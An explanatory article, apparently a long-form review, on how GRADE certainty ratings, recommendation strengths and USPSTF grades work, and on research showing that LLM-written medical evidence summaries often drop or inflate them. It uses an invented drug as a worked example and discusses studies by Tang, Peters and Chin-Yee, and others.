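# AI summaries of medical evidence: what happens when the strength of the evidence and the recommendation are left out

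## What do evidence grades and recommendation strengths tell a clinician?

An evidence summary is a short account, for clinicians, of what research shows about a treatment, a test or a risk. Editors and guideline bodies have written these summaries for decades. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to generate text, now produce them too, and clinicians increasingly read them. Either kind of summary can report a finding correctly but omit how certain the evidence is, how strongly an expert panel recommends acting on it, or whether any panel has made a recommendation. Medicine has formal ratings for certainty and for strength, but a reader who does not know them will not notice when they are missing.

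The demand for summaries comes from evidence-based medicine, in which clinicians base decisions about each patient on the best current research, their own experience and the patient's wishes. Few clinicians have time to read that research. *Automated text summarisation and evidence-based medicine* (Sarker, Mollá and Paris, 2017) cites studies from around 2000 which found that searching for an answer took more than 30 minutes on average, while doctors usually spent about two minutes.

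### From a clinical question to an estimate

Researchers usually define a question about treatment by its population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). "Does this drug work?" becomes "In adults with an irregular heartbeat, does this drug, compared with placebo, prevent strokes?" Each part limits what the answer covers. A trial against placebo doesn't show whether the new drug works better than the one a patient already takes, and a trial in adults under 60 may be a poor guide to treating an 85-year-old patient.

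The best single test of a treatment is normally a randomised trial, in which investigators assign patients to the intervention or the comparison by chance. The groups then differ at the start only by luck, so a later difference in outcomes probably comes from the treatment. In an observational study, doctors and patients choose the treatment, so the people who take a drug may have been healthier or sicker to begin with than those who don't. A systematic review finds, appraises and combines all the research on one question by a stated method. It often includes a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies into one estimate.

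This example uses an invented drug and fictional numbers. A systematic review has pooled several randomised trials of the drug. Of every 1,000 patients who took a placebo, 100 had the event the drug is meant to prevent, such as a stroke, compared with 80 of every 1,000 who took the drug. The relative risk is 80 divided by 100, or 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.07. The drug also causes 10 extra bleeds per 1,000 patients.

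"A 20% reduction" and "20 fewer events per 1,000" both describe this result. The first is a relative effect and the second an absolute one. Relative effects tend to hold steady across groups of patients, while absolute effects depend on how much risk a patient had to start with. For that reason, as Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, explain, reviewers generally pool the relative effect and then convert it:

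risk with treatment = relative risk × risk without treatment

For the invented drug, this gives 0.80 × 100 = 80 per 1,000. For patients whose untreated risk is only 10 per 1,000, it gives 8, so the drug prevents 2 events per 1,000. If the drug still causes 10 extra bleeds per 1,000, it causes five bleeds for each event it prevents, even though the relative reduction is still 20%. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example for hip fractures. A relative risk of 0.84 means about 3 fewer fractures per 1,000 older adults when the starting risk is 20 per 1,000, and 32 fewer when it is 200.

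The confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the estimate. Statisticians construct a 95% interval so that, if they repeated the study many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The same multiplication converts the interval's limits of 0.60 and 1.07 into 60 and 107 events per 1,000 patients, so the data are compatible with anything from 40 fewer events to 7 more. The interval includes a relative risk of 1, which means no difference. The best estimate is still 20 fewer events, but the trials were too small to rule out no benefit or slight harm. Some readers mistakenly conclude from such an interval that the drug has no effect, which Santesso and colleagues specifically warn against.

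An interval's width depends on factors such as the number of patients and the variation between results. It doesn't account for badly run trials, unpublished studies, or differences between the patients studied and the one in the clinic. Santesso and colleagues point out that these problems would widen the interval if anyone knew how to include them. Because an interval can be narrow even when the estimate is biased, reviewers need another way to express how far to trust the estimate.

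### How reviewers rate certainty

The most widely used method is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). More than 100 organisations have adopted it, including the World Health Organization. Cochrane, the best-known publisher of systematic reviews, requires it. In GRADE, certainty of evidence means how confident one can be that an estimate is close to the true effect. Older GRADE papers call this "quality of evidence".

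Reviewers first rate evidence from randomised trials as high certainty and evidence from observational studies as low certainty, then check for five possible reasons to lower the rating. Schünemann and colleagues give real examples of most of these reasons.

- **Risk of bias.** The studies have flaws in design or conduct. The evidence on surgery for a slipped disc, a year or more later, came from one study in which the allocation was poorly concealed and the surgeon, who knew who had had the operation, rated the results.
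- **Inconsistency.** The studies give widely different results and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness.** The studies answer a slightly different question, for instance because most patients in trials of a heart treatment also had diabetes.
- **Imprecision.** There were few patients or few events, so the interval is wide.
- **Publication bias.** Studies with disappointing results may be missing. Fourteen studies of flavonoids for haemorrhoids showed large benefits, but they enrolled only 1,432 patients in all and most had heavy involvement from sponsors.

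Reviewers usually lower the rating by one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one, and the lowest possible rating is "very low". They can also raise the rating of observational evidence, most often because the effect is too large for bias to explain. For example, the odds of a head injury were roughly a third as high for cyclists who wore helmets as for those who didn't.

The evidence for the invented drug starts at high certainty because it comes from randomised trials. It loses a level for imprecision because the interval runs from a large benefit to a small harm. If many patients also dropped out of the trials, it would lose another level for risk of bias and end at low. Real evidence often has both problems. In a review of probiotics for children taking antibiotics, reproduced in the Cochrane chapter, the relative risk of diarrhoea in children over five was 0.81, with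 an interval from 0.53 to 1.21. The reviewers rated the certainty of that result low for the same two reasons. For children under five, the relative risk was 0.41 and the certainty was moderate.

Reviewers grade the evidence for each outcome separately, so one review can contain several grades. In a review of compression stockings for long flights, the certainty of the evidence was high for symptomless clots in the deep veins, moderate for clots in the surface veins and low for swelling. A single grade for the whole review would be wrong for at least two of these outcomes.

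GRADE also has rules for stating a rating in a sentence. Santesso and colleagues provide standard wording for each level, which is applied here to the invented drug. The meanings follow the definitions in *The European Multidisciplinary Evidence‐Based Guideline on Pancreatic Cancer*.

| Certainty | What it means | Standard wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is close to the estimate | The drug reduces events |
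| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different | The drug probably reduces events |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different | The drug may reduce events |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of the drug on events |

The verb phrase shows the size of the effect ("reduces slightly", "results in a large reduction"), and the qualifier shows the certainty. High-certainty findings have no qualifier, so deleting "may" makes a low-certainty finding read as a high-certainty one.

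Some readers may not interpret the wording as its designers intended. Santesso and colleagues tested it in workshops and in a survey of 110 people, of whom 72% were methodologists and 13% described themselves as readers of reviews. Respondents judged whether a sentence was acceptable, but the survey did not test whether a busy clinician who reads "may" thinks of low certainty. Some respondents objected that "may" could equally mean "may not". GRADE's guidance also allows authors to give the estimate and its interval and then state the level of certainty, as in "low-certainty evidence", which is harder to misread.

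### Why a recommendation has its own rating

A certainty rating describes how much confidence to place in an estimate. It does not settle what a clinician should do, and most systematic reviews do not try to settle that. According to the *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013), reviews should typically stop at the certainty ratings and leave recommendations to guideline panels, which weigh the evidence alongside costs and what patients want.

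A panel recommends for or against an option, and rates the recommendation strong or conditional. (Many GRADE papers call conditional recommendations "weak", a label some panels dislike because readers confuse it with weak evidence.) Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues (2013) explain the difference in *GRADE guidelines* by what informed patients would choose. A strong recommendation means that all or almost all would take the recommended option. Folate before and during pregnancy merits a strong recommendation because it prevents a catastrophic birth defect, costs little and has no proven harms. A conditional recommendation means that most would take the option, but a substantial number would not. Their example is chemotherapy after surgery for early breast cancer, because some women judge that a small gain in survival does not justify the side effects.

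Many guidelines use "we recommend" for strong recommendations and "we suggest" for conditional ones. The *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering* uses "clinicians should" and "clinicians can consider" instead. It also gives each recommendation a certainty rating, or the label "Clinical Consensus" if it rests on the panel's agreement. Like "may" and "probably", these conventions need explaining. Andrews and colleagues compared three pairs of phrases in a randomised trial and found that none was clearly better than the others at conveying the strength of a recommendation.

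The strength of a recommendation depends on more than the certainty of the evidence. Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues (2013), in the next article of the same series, list three other factors: the balance of benefits and harms, how much patients' values vary (and how well the panel knows them), and the use of resources. A high rating for certainty therefore doesn't guarantee a strong recommendation, or the reverse. Good trials show that long-term warfarin, a blood thinner, prevents further clots in people who have had a first clot in a deep vein without an obvious cause. But warfarin also causes bleeding and is a nuisance to take. Patients reasonably differ on whether the benefit is worth these drawbacks, so the *GRADE Handbook* advises a conditional recommendation despite high certainty. In severe infection, by contrast, no randomised trial has compared rapid antibiotics with unhurried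 ones, but a panel would very likely make a strong recommendation for rapid treatment because the benefits so clearly outweigh the drawbacks.

A difference in values alone can reverse the direction of a recommendation. Two panels in one guideline project used the same trial to compare clopidogrel with aspirin in patients with diseased arteries. The stroke panel recommended clopidogrel because it put a high value on a small reduction in strokes, while the peripheral vascular disease panel recommended aspirin because it put a high value on avoiding the expense.

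Strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence are supposed to be rare. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), a recent restatement of the method, reserves them for special circumstances, and the 2013 guidance describes five. One is a life-threatening condition in which weak evidence suggests a treatment helps, as with vitamin K for a patient on warfarin who is bleeding into the brain. Another is a doubtful benefit with a well-established harm or cost, which can justify a strong recommendation against whole-body scans for cancer. In two more, the alternatives appear to work equally well and one looks less harmful. The last is a modest benefit with a possible catastrophic harm, as with testosterone for men who have prostate cancer.

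Many doctors once urged women to take hormone replacement therapy after the menopause, although the evidence for it was uncertain. In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that it substantially reduced heart disease, and equally weak evidence suggested that it increased breast cancer. Guideline panels still recommended the therapy, and they presented their recommendations as strong, or doctors at least understood them that way. Randomised trials later refuted the benefit to the heart, at least for women well past the menopause, and confirmed the risk of breast cancer. Andrews and colleagues argue that the evidence justified only a conditional recommendation, perhaps even one against the therapy.

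### The invented drug under two pairs of ratings

Suppose a panel has made a conditional recommendation for the invented drug, based on low-certainty evidence. A clinician who knows this discusses the choice with the patient. The drug may prevent about 20 events per 1,000 patients, though the trials do not rule out that it prevents none, and about 10 more patients per 1,000 will bleed. A patient who has watched a parent live with a stroke may well take it, while one who has already had a serious bleed may decline, and the clinician has no reason to press. A hospital should not count untreated patients as a failure of care either, since the panel expected some patients to refuse.

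Now suppose the same estimate, 100 events falling to 80, came from larger and better trials, with an interval from 0.72 to 0.89. Certainty is high for both the benefit and the bleeds, and the recommendation is strong. The clinician would offer the drug as normal care to nearly every eligible patient, and would spend most of the conversation on taking it properly and watching for bleeding. If an eligible patient was not on the drug, the clinician would ask why. A patient could still refuse, but the clinician would want to be sure the refusal was informed.

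A rough calculation shows why certainty matters here. One American guideline on blood thinners assumed that typical patients consider one stroke as bad as three serious bleeds in the gut. If the events are strokes and the bleeds are of that kind, preventing 20 strokes is equivalent to preventing 60 bleeds, far more than the 10 the drug causes. At the unfavourable end of the wide interval, however, the drug adds 7 strokes as well as 10 bleeds. At the unfavourable end of the narrow interval, it still prevents 11 strokes, equivalent to 33 bleeds. Whether to discuss the drug or routinely offer it therefore depends on how far one can trust the estimate. "The drug lowered events from 100 to 80 per 1,000" is accurate in both cases, so a clinician who read only that could not tell which one applied.

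### A second system: letter grades

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), which makes recommendations about screening and other preventive care, uses its own letter grades instead of GRADE. According to USPSTF's *Methods for Arriving at a Recommendation*, its members first judge certainty, then the size of the net benefit (benefit minus harm), and combine the two in a grid to get one grade. An A means high certainty of a substantial net benefit. A C means at least moderate certainty that the net benefit is small, so clinicians should offer the service selectively. A D is a recommendation against the service. The grades also affect insurance coverage, because the Affordable Care Act of 2010 required private insurers to cover services graded A or B without a charge to the patient, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists.

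A letter grade is easy to copy into a summary, but it leaves out some of the reasoning behind it. Under USPSTF's *U.S. Preventive Services Task Force Ratings*, a B can mean high certainty of a moderate benefit or moderate certainty of a moderate to substantial one. Grades also apply to particular groups of people. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force* reports that colorectal cancer screening has a B at ages 45 to 49, an A from 50 to 75 and a C after that. A summary that gives the grade only as an A therefore overgeneralises, because that grade applies only to patients aged 50 to 75.

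When the evidence is insufficient to recommend for or against a service, the USPSTF issues an "I statement" instead of a recommendation. An I statement is easy to confuse with a D grade, which is advice not to provide the service.

### How software produces a summary

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice for decisions about patients. It includes both simple alerts, such as drug interaction warnings, and programs that answer a typed question with a paragraph about the evidence. LLMs have made the second kind far more common. An LLM learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text, then generates its answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before.

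Summarisation software is either extractive, copying sentences unchanged from the source, or abstractive, composing new ones. LLMs normally summarise abstractively. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe both approaches in *Natural Language Processing in Support of Evidence-based Medicine*, a review of 129 studies of language software for medical evidence. They state that a summary should include all the important outcomes, the certainty of the evidence, and the treatment's desirable and undesirable consequences.

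Many tools use retrieval, in which the software first searches a collection of documents and then gives the LLM the passages it finds along with the question. The ratings available to report depend on the type of document it finds. A report of a single trial normally has no GRADE rating, because GRADE applies to a whole body of evidence. A Cochrane review should have a certainty rating for each important outcome but usually makes no recommendation. A guideline that follows GRADE has both certainty ratings and recommendations. If a summary contains no recommendation, a clinician who sees only the summary can't tell whether the source had none or the LLM left it out.

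## How can a summary lose evidence grades and recommendations?

An LLM that summarises a guideline can leave out the recommendation, a certainty rating or a harm. It can also change a single word, or add advice that nobody gave. The invented drug shows what each change does. Suppose that the events are strokes, that the trials enrolled only adults under 75 with an irregular heartbeat, and that the reviewers rated the evidence on bleeding as moderate certainty. A faithful summary would then read:

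> In adults under 75 with an irregular heartbeat, the drug may reduce strokes, from 100 to 80 per 1,000 patients (95% confidence interval 60 to 107; low certainty). It probably causes about 10 extra serious bleeds per 1,000 (moderate certainty). The guideline panel suggests offering the drug (conditional recommendation).

Each row of this table shows one change to that summary.

| Change | How the altered part reads |
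|---|---|
| The certainty rating is missing | "… the drug may reduce strokes, from 100 to 80 per 1,000 patients (95% confidence interval 60 to 107)." |
| "May" becomes "does" | "… the drug reduces strokes, from 100 to 80 per 1,000 patients …" |
| The interval is missing | "… from 100 to 80 per 1,000 patients (low certainty)." |
| The population is missing | "The drug may reduce strokes …" |
| The harms are missing | The sentence about bleeds is gone. |
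| A conditional recommendation becomes unconditional | "The guideline panel recommends offering the drug." |
| The recommendation is missing | The last sentence is gone. |
| A finding becomes advice | The source is a systematic review with no recommendation, but the summary ends: "Clinicians should offer the drug." |

### Changes to the finding

The reviewers lowered the evidence rating for the drug twice, once for imprecision and once because many patients dropped out of the trials. A clinician can see the imprecision in the confidence interval, but only the rating reflects the dropouts. If the summary omits the rating, it gives no hint of a flaw in the trials beyond the word "may," which many readers would take for ordinary scientific caution. If it keeps the rating but omits the interval, the clinician knows to be wary, but not that the drug might slightly increase strokes.

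Changing "may reduce" to "reduces" raises the claim by two levels, from low certainty to high. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a patient's X-ray report rather than from research evidence. The report mentioned chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but a small LLM's paraphrase stated that the disease was the cause.

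Human authors made the same kinds of error long before LLMs. *A new classification of spin in systematic reviews and meta-analyses* (Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) identified 39 types of "spin", defined as reporting, deliberate or not, that makes a treatment look more effective or safer than the results show. One type is failing to report a wide confidence interval. Another is claiming that a treatment is safe because a harm was not statistically significant. One review concluded that albumin, a blood protein that doctors infuse into seriously ill patients, was safe. The pooled relative risk of death was 1.11, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.28, so the data were compatible with 28% more deaths. An LLM that summarised this conclusion faithfully would repeat the mistake, and comparing the summary with the conclusion would not reveal it.

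A summary can lose some or all of the detail about who was studied. In *FactPICO* (2024), an evaluation of LLM-written plain-language summaries of trial reports, annotators rated each summary's description of the population as accurate; vague or slightly inaccurate; severely inaccurate or without critical descriptors; or missing. For the invented drug, "people with a heart condition" would be vague, while "adults" would lack the critical descriptors. A clinician who read either might apply the result to an 85-year-old, although the trials enrolled nobody of that age.

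If a summary omits the harms, a clinician can't weigh them against the benefit, and omitting the population as well makes the problem worse. In patients with a normal heartbeat, whose starting risk of stroke might be only 10 per 1,000, the drug could cause five serious bleeds for each stroke it prevents. A clinician whose summary left out both the population and the harms would expect 20 fewer strokes and no extra bleeds in these patients.

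### Changes to the recommendation

Guidelines often signal the strength of a recommendation with a single verb, "recommend" for strong and "suggest" for conditional. The two verbs have such similar meanings in everyday English that an LLM could swap them while rephrasing a sentence without appearing to change what it means.

The swap would hide the need to discuss the drug with each patient. It could also lead a health service to adopt the drug as policy without the substantial debate that the *S3 Guideline for the treatment of psoriasis vulgaris, adapted from EuroGuiDerm* calls for after a weak (conditional) recommendation. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* (2026), an analysis based on four European guidelines on bowel endoscopy, warns that LLMs may turn cautious guideline statements into definitive advice. "Patients must take the drug" would overstate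 even a strong recommendation. The *Allergic Rhinitis and Its Impact on Asthma (ARIA)‐EAACI Guidelines*, which cover nasal treatments for hay fever, encourage clinicians to adapt the advice to each patient.

When a summary leaves out the recommendation entirely, the remaining finding can suggest the opposite of what the panel advised. If the panel had advised against the invented drug because of the bleeding, a summary without that advice would still report fewer strokes, and a clinician could easily take this as a reason to prescribe it. A panel may also examine a question and leave it open. The psoriasis guideline's standard wording for this is "We cannot make a recommendation for or against", followed by the treatment. A clinician whose summary omits that sentence can't know that the panel tried to answer the question but could not.

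A summary can also add advice that the source did not give. A systematic review may report that a drug prevents strokes, but "clinicians should offer the drug" adds a judgement about bleeding, cost and patients' wishes that no guideline panel has made. Yavchitz and colleagues asked 122 people from Cochrane to rank 21 types of spin in abstracts by how likely each was to distort a reader's interpretation. They ranked recommendations for practice that the findings did not support first. The ranking reflects expert opinion, since the survey did not test what readers understood.

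*Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair* (2026) reports a similar error by an LLM that worked through the steps of writing a guideline on hernias that form beside a stoma, a surgical opening in the abdomen. Where the evidence was of very low certainty, the LLM tended to write conditional recommendations, whereas the European Hernia Society's panel had stayed neutral.

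### Summaries that are too cautious

Yavchitz and colleagues counted only errors that make a treatment look better. LLMs also understate certainty, although most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested were 1.5 to 2 times more likely to raise the certainty of a sentence than to lower it. Too much caution about a benefit may lead a clinician to withhold a useful treatment, and too much caution about a harm may lead them to give a treatment they should have withheld. For example, if there is moderately good evidence that a drug causes bleeding, a summary that says "It is very uncertain whether the drug causes bleeding" would give a clinician little reason to worry about it.

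Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, describe an LLM's summary of a Cochrane abstract about a procedure to treat narrowed arteries in the brain. The abstract reported moderate-certainty evidence that adding the procedure to drug treatment increased the short-term risk of stroke and death. The summary called this evidence low quality, which made the procedure look less dangerous than the review had found.

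### The study that named many of these errors

Tang and colleagues collected the abstracts of 53 Cochrane reviews in six fields: Alzheimer's disease, kidney disease, oesophageal cancer, neurological conditions, skin disorders and heart failure. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and the original ChatGPT. ChatGPT summarised each review twice, once from everything in the abstract except the conclusions and once from the objectives and main results alone. GPT-3.5 received only the objectives and main results. The researchers always asked for a four-sentence summary.

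One expert in each field read the abstract with four summaries in random order: the three from the LLMs and the review authors' own conclusions. The expert rated each summary for coherence, factual consistency, comprehensiveness and potential for harm, and explained any low score in writing. The researchers then sorted these comments into types of error.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
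| Contradiction | The summary conflicts with the source | Antipsychotics "work" for psychosis in dementia, though the review found a negligible effect |
| Certainty illusion | The summary is more certain, or less certain, than the source | The artery procedure described above |
| Fabricated error | A statement has no basis in the source | Exercise improves quality of life in people with neck pain, an outcome the review does not mention |
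| Fabricated attribute | The summary adds a detail | Narrowed arteries become "recent" and "severe" |
| Omitted attribute | The summary lacks a detail | The type of dementia is missing, so the conclusion is an overgeneralisation |
| Distorted attribute | A detail is wrong | Four trials instead of two |

These names cover several of the changes to the invented drug's summary. Changing "may" to "does" creates a certainty illusion, and dropping "under 75" omits an attribute. The scheme has no category for the strength of a recommendation, probably because Cochrane reviews usually don't make recommendations.

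ChatGPT did best when it received only the objectives and main results. Fewer than 10% of those summaries contained factual inconsistencies, and fewer than 10% were potentially harmful. When it received the whole abstract, it made more errors and left out more important content. The experts attributed potential harm mainly to misinterpretation (contradictions and certainty illusions) and to missing content, such as part of the review's question. They found no harm from errors in attributes, such as a wrong number of trials, but the sample was too small to rule out harm from other errors of this kind.

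OpenAI replaced both models long ago, so the percentages are weak evidence about current LLMs. Only one expert judged the summaries in each field, so a difference between fields may only be a difference between experts. The experts estimated harm by reading the summaries, and no clinician acted on them. The task was also fairly easy, because a Cochrane abstract is short and the main results have already been picked out. The percentages don't show how often the LLMs left out a certainty rating, because the researchers did not count that error separately.

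The experts judged that 28% of the human-written conclusions contained fabricated statements, a higher proportion than in the LLMs' summaries. But the experts had seen only the abstracts, and review authors draw their conclusions from the whole review. For example, the severity of the patients' narrowed arteries was missing from one abstract but appeared in the full text. Tang and colleagues therefore left the human-written conclusions out of their comparison charts. Seeing only the abstract also limits checks for missing content, because if the abstract contains no certainty ratings, an expert can't tell that the summary should have had them.

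### Separate scores for direction and strength

A year before Tang and colleagues named the certainty illusion, Otmakhova and colleagues (2022) scored the strength of a claim, which they called "modality", separately from its direction. They examined summaries by earlier models and also scored fluency and whether the population, intervention and outcome were correct. *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (2023) turned their scheme into eight questions for human raters and, as its title suggests, compared the answers with automatic scores.

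Direction is whether the evidence shows a positive effect, a negative effect or none. Modality is how strong that evidence is. "The drug reduces strokes" and "the drug may reduce strokes" have the same direction but different modality. Changing "may reduce" to "may increase" changes only the direction. A rater who scored direction alone would accept "reduces" as a correct summary of "may reduce".

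*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent scheme, which applies to guidelines. The scheme has separate categories for a wrong population, a wrong strength or certainty, and the omission of a critical qualifier. An omission is critical if it materially changes the scope, conditions, strength or interpretation of a recommendation, and minor otherwise.

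One experiment tested guideline updates rather than summaries. Each of 14 LLMs received an old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, and had to write the updated recommendation. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the general change in 98.0% of 1,709 cases but included every clinically important part in only 77.9%. So even a strong recent model can lose details from a text it has just been given. In a separate check of 300 answers, two clinicians judged 144 incomplete, and 61 of those clinically wrong. The other 83 were still consistent with the new guideline, so counting omissions alone would exaggerate the danger.

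### Why a summary can be accurate and still mislead

Many automatic fact-checkers split a text into short statements and look for evidence for each one. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, explain that these statements often lose their context. Their example is a sentence that gives France's population in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. If a checker separates the number from the date and the exclusion, it may mark the number right or wrong for the wrong reasons. TriQua attaches such qualifiers to the main statement and checks each one.

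This helps only with qualifiers that are in the summary. Fact-checkers commonly score precision:

precision = statements the evidence supports ÷ all statements in the summary

Suppose a full summary of the invented drug contains ten statements, and one is slightly wrong because it gives 12 extra bleeds instead of 10, so the summary's precision is 90%. A summary containing only "the drug lowered strokes from 100 to 80 per 1,000" scores 100%, although it omits the interval, the harms, both ratings and the population. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that precision can favour short answers, and TriQua's own score is a form of precision. Some other systems also measure recall, the share of expected facts that the text includes, but someone must first choose those facts, and people may disagree about the choice.

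Readers also draw conclusions that no sentence states. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) calls a text misleading if it is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported. A clinician who reads that the drug reduced strokes may reasonably assume that the writer would have mentioned any serious doubts, and so wrongly conclude that the evidence is solid. The summary never states that conclusion, so a sentence-by-sentence check won't catch it.

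Overcautious summaries can also pass a check against the source, because a definite claim logically implies a weaker one. "Tariffs will go up" implies "it is possible that tariffs will go up", but people who hear the second sentence infer that tariffs might not go up. Similarly, a checker could accept "the drug may cause bleeding" when the source had established that it does cause bleeding.

Which facts a summary omits can matter as much as how many. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), groups of LLMs discussed news articles, and an evaluation compared the facts left after each discussion with the full list to judge whether they would seriously mislead a reader. Discussions that lost more facts were more likely to end in a misleading account. But losing caveats, constraints or counterevidence could make the remaining facts misleading even when a fair amount of the article was retained.

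## How often do AI summaries overstate research findings?

How often AI summaries overstate research findings depends on which LLM wrote the summary, what the user asked for and what the researchers counted as an overstatement. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries from ten LLMs and found rates from about zero to 73%. Each LLM received the text to summarise, so a failed search could not explain an error.

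Most of the summaries (4,300) covered 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from science journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 covered 100 full reports of clinical studies. Two coders then looked for three kinds of broad claim in the results reported in each original and summary.

- **Generic statements** apply a finding to a whole category without saying how many members it covers. A trial in hip and knee surgery found that patients on aspirin had more clots within 90 days than patients on enoxaparin. Llama 3.3's summary stated that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin".
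- **Present-tense claims** turn what happened in one study into what happens generally. In one abstract, caffeinated coffee "did not" cause significantly more early heartbeats, while in ChatGPT-3.5's summary it "does not".
- **Action-guiding claims** tell people what to do. One abstract described its results as supporting the Mediterranean diet for heart patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary stated that the diet "should be considered".

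A text with at least one such claim counted as generalised. Peters and Chin-Yee did not ask whether a broad claim was true, only whether the original had made one. Their main rate is a subtraction:

overgeneralisation rate = share of summaries with a broad claim − share of originals with one

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad claim, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. The difference gives a rate of 45%. The table shows the rates for these abstracts when the LLM was asked only for a summary and when it was also told not to introduce inaccuracies.

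| LLM | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | −1% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 67% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30% | 36% |
| Llama 2 70B | 31% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 73% |

The range of 26% to 73% in the study's abstract covers only DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. When the LLMs changed the breadth of a claim, they mostly widened it. Given the plain request, ChatGPT-4o added a broad claim in its summaries of 48 of the medical abstracts and removed one in only three.

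Asking for accuracy made most of the LLMs worse. Across all the abstract summaries, it roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, but they did not test this. They also tried only one wording of the request, so a more specific one might still help. A third prompt, which told the LLM to take a deep breath and work step by step, made no significant difference. The "temperature" setting controls how random the output is. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad claim by 76%, but many chat applications don't let users change it.

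Newer models generally did worse. The clearest case is Llama. The researchers ran both versions in the same way, at the same temperature, and the rate rose from 31% to 69%. They ran GPT-4 Turbo at a fixed temperature but used ChatGPT-4o through its website, where the temperature is unknown, so the setting could explain part of the increase between those two models. ChatGPT-4.5, the newest OpenAI model they tested, did better than ChatGPT-4o.

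### What the rate measures

All three kinds of broad claim are usually in the present tense, and generic statements are by definition. The main rate is therefore close to the rate of changes in tense. In Peters and Chin-Yee's breakdown for four older LLMs, the number of summaries that introduced a broad claim equals the number that changed from past to present tense for each LLM and prompt.

Some of these changes would matter to a clinician. One trial found that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with placebo, and added the claim that the drug is safe. Other changes are trivial. DeepSeek's summary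 of a study of weight-loss surgery changed "was associated" with less cancer to "is associated", and this also counted as an overgeneralisation.

In the same breakdown, the four older LLMs wrote 800 summaries of abstracts under the plain request. They added advice (an action-guiding claim) in 19 and dropped it in 30. The counts are small, and the advice came from individual studies, not guideline panels. Still, these LLMs dropped advice at least as often as they added it. The main rate does not show this because it is a net figure for all three kinds of claim.

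### Whether experts read broad claims narrowly

Generic statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" don't mention which patients the trials enrolled. They are harmless shorthand among experts if experts automatically supply such limits. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, with 240 people who had graduate degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine, and 192 who did not. Each participant read 18 one-sentence findings, some generic, some in the past tense and some hedged with "might" or "the study suggests", and rated on five-point scales how widely each finding applied and how credible it was.

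The wording of a finding made more difference to experts than to laypeople. Biomedical researchers rated generic findings about half a point less widely applicable than laypeople did, and when the sentence was in the past tense, their ratings fell by a quarter of a point more than laypeople's. Psychologists rated generic findings about a third of a point lower than laypeople did, and their ratings fell by about half a point more than laypeople's for the past tense. These experts distrusted generic statements but still read them as broader than past-tense ones, which suggests they don't treat generic statements as already limited. Broadening a sentence therefore changes what an expert understands from it.

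The evidence is weaker for practising clinicians. At most 23 of the 65 biomedical experts were doctors, and all participants read isolated sentences. For hedged wording, which is closer to GRADE's "may", the biomedical researchers did not differ significantly from laypeople in how much they adjusted their ratings.

### Whether the abstract is a fair yardstick

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that abstracts are the most restrained part of a scientific article. Authors interpret their results in the discussion section, and readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation. On this view, many of the "errors" are ordinary scientific inference, and the study cannot distinguish them from real exaggeration. Peters and Chin-Yee anticipate this objection, arguing that a user who asks only for a summary should get the original's claims, whether or not a broader claim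 would be justified.

Grawitch is right that the study measures fidelity to a text. But the assumption that abstracts are especially cautious may not hold in medicine. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an LLM rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of published articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. The LLM may have misjudged strength, but if its ratings are right, Peters and Chin-Yee's rates miss any exaggeration already in the abstract, as well as counting some harmless rewording as overstatement.

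### How human summarisers compare

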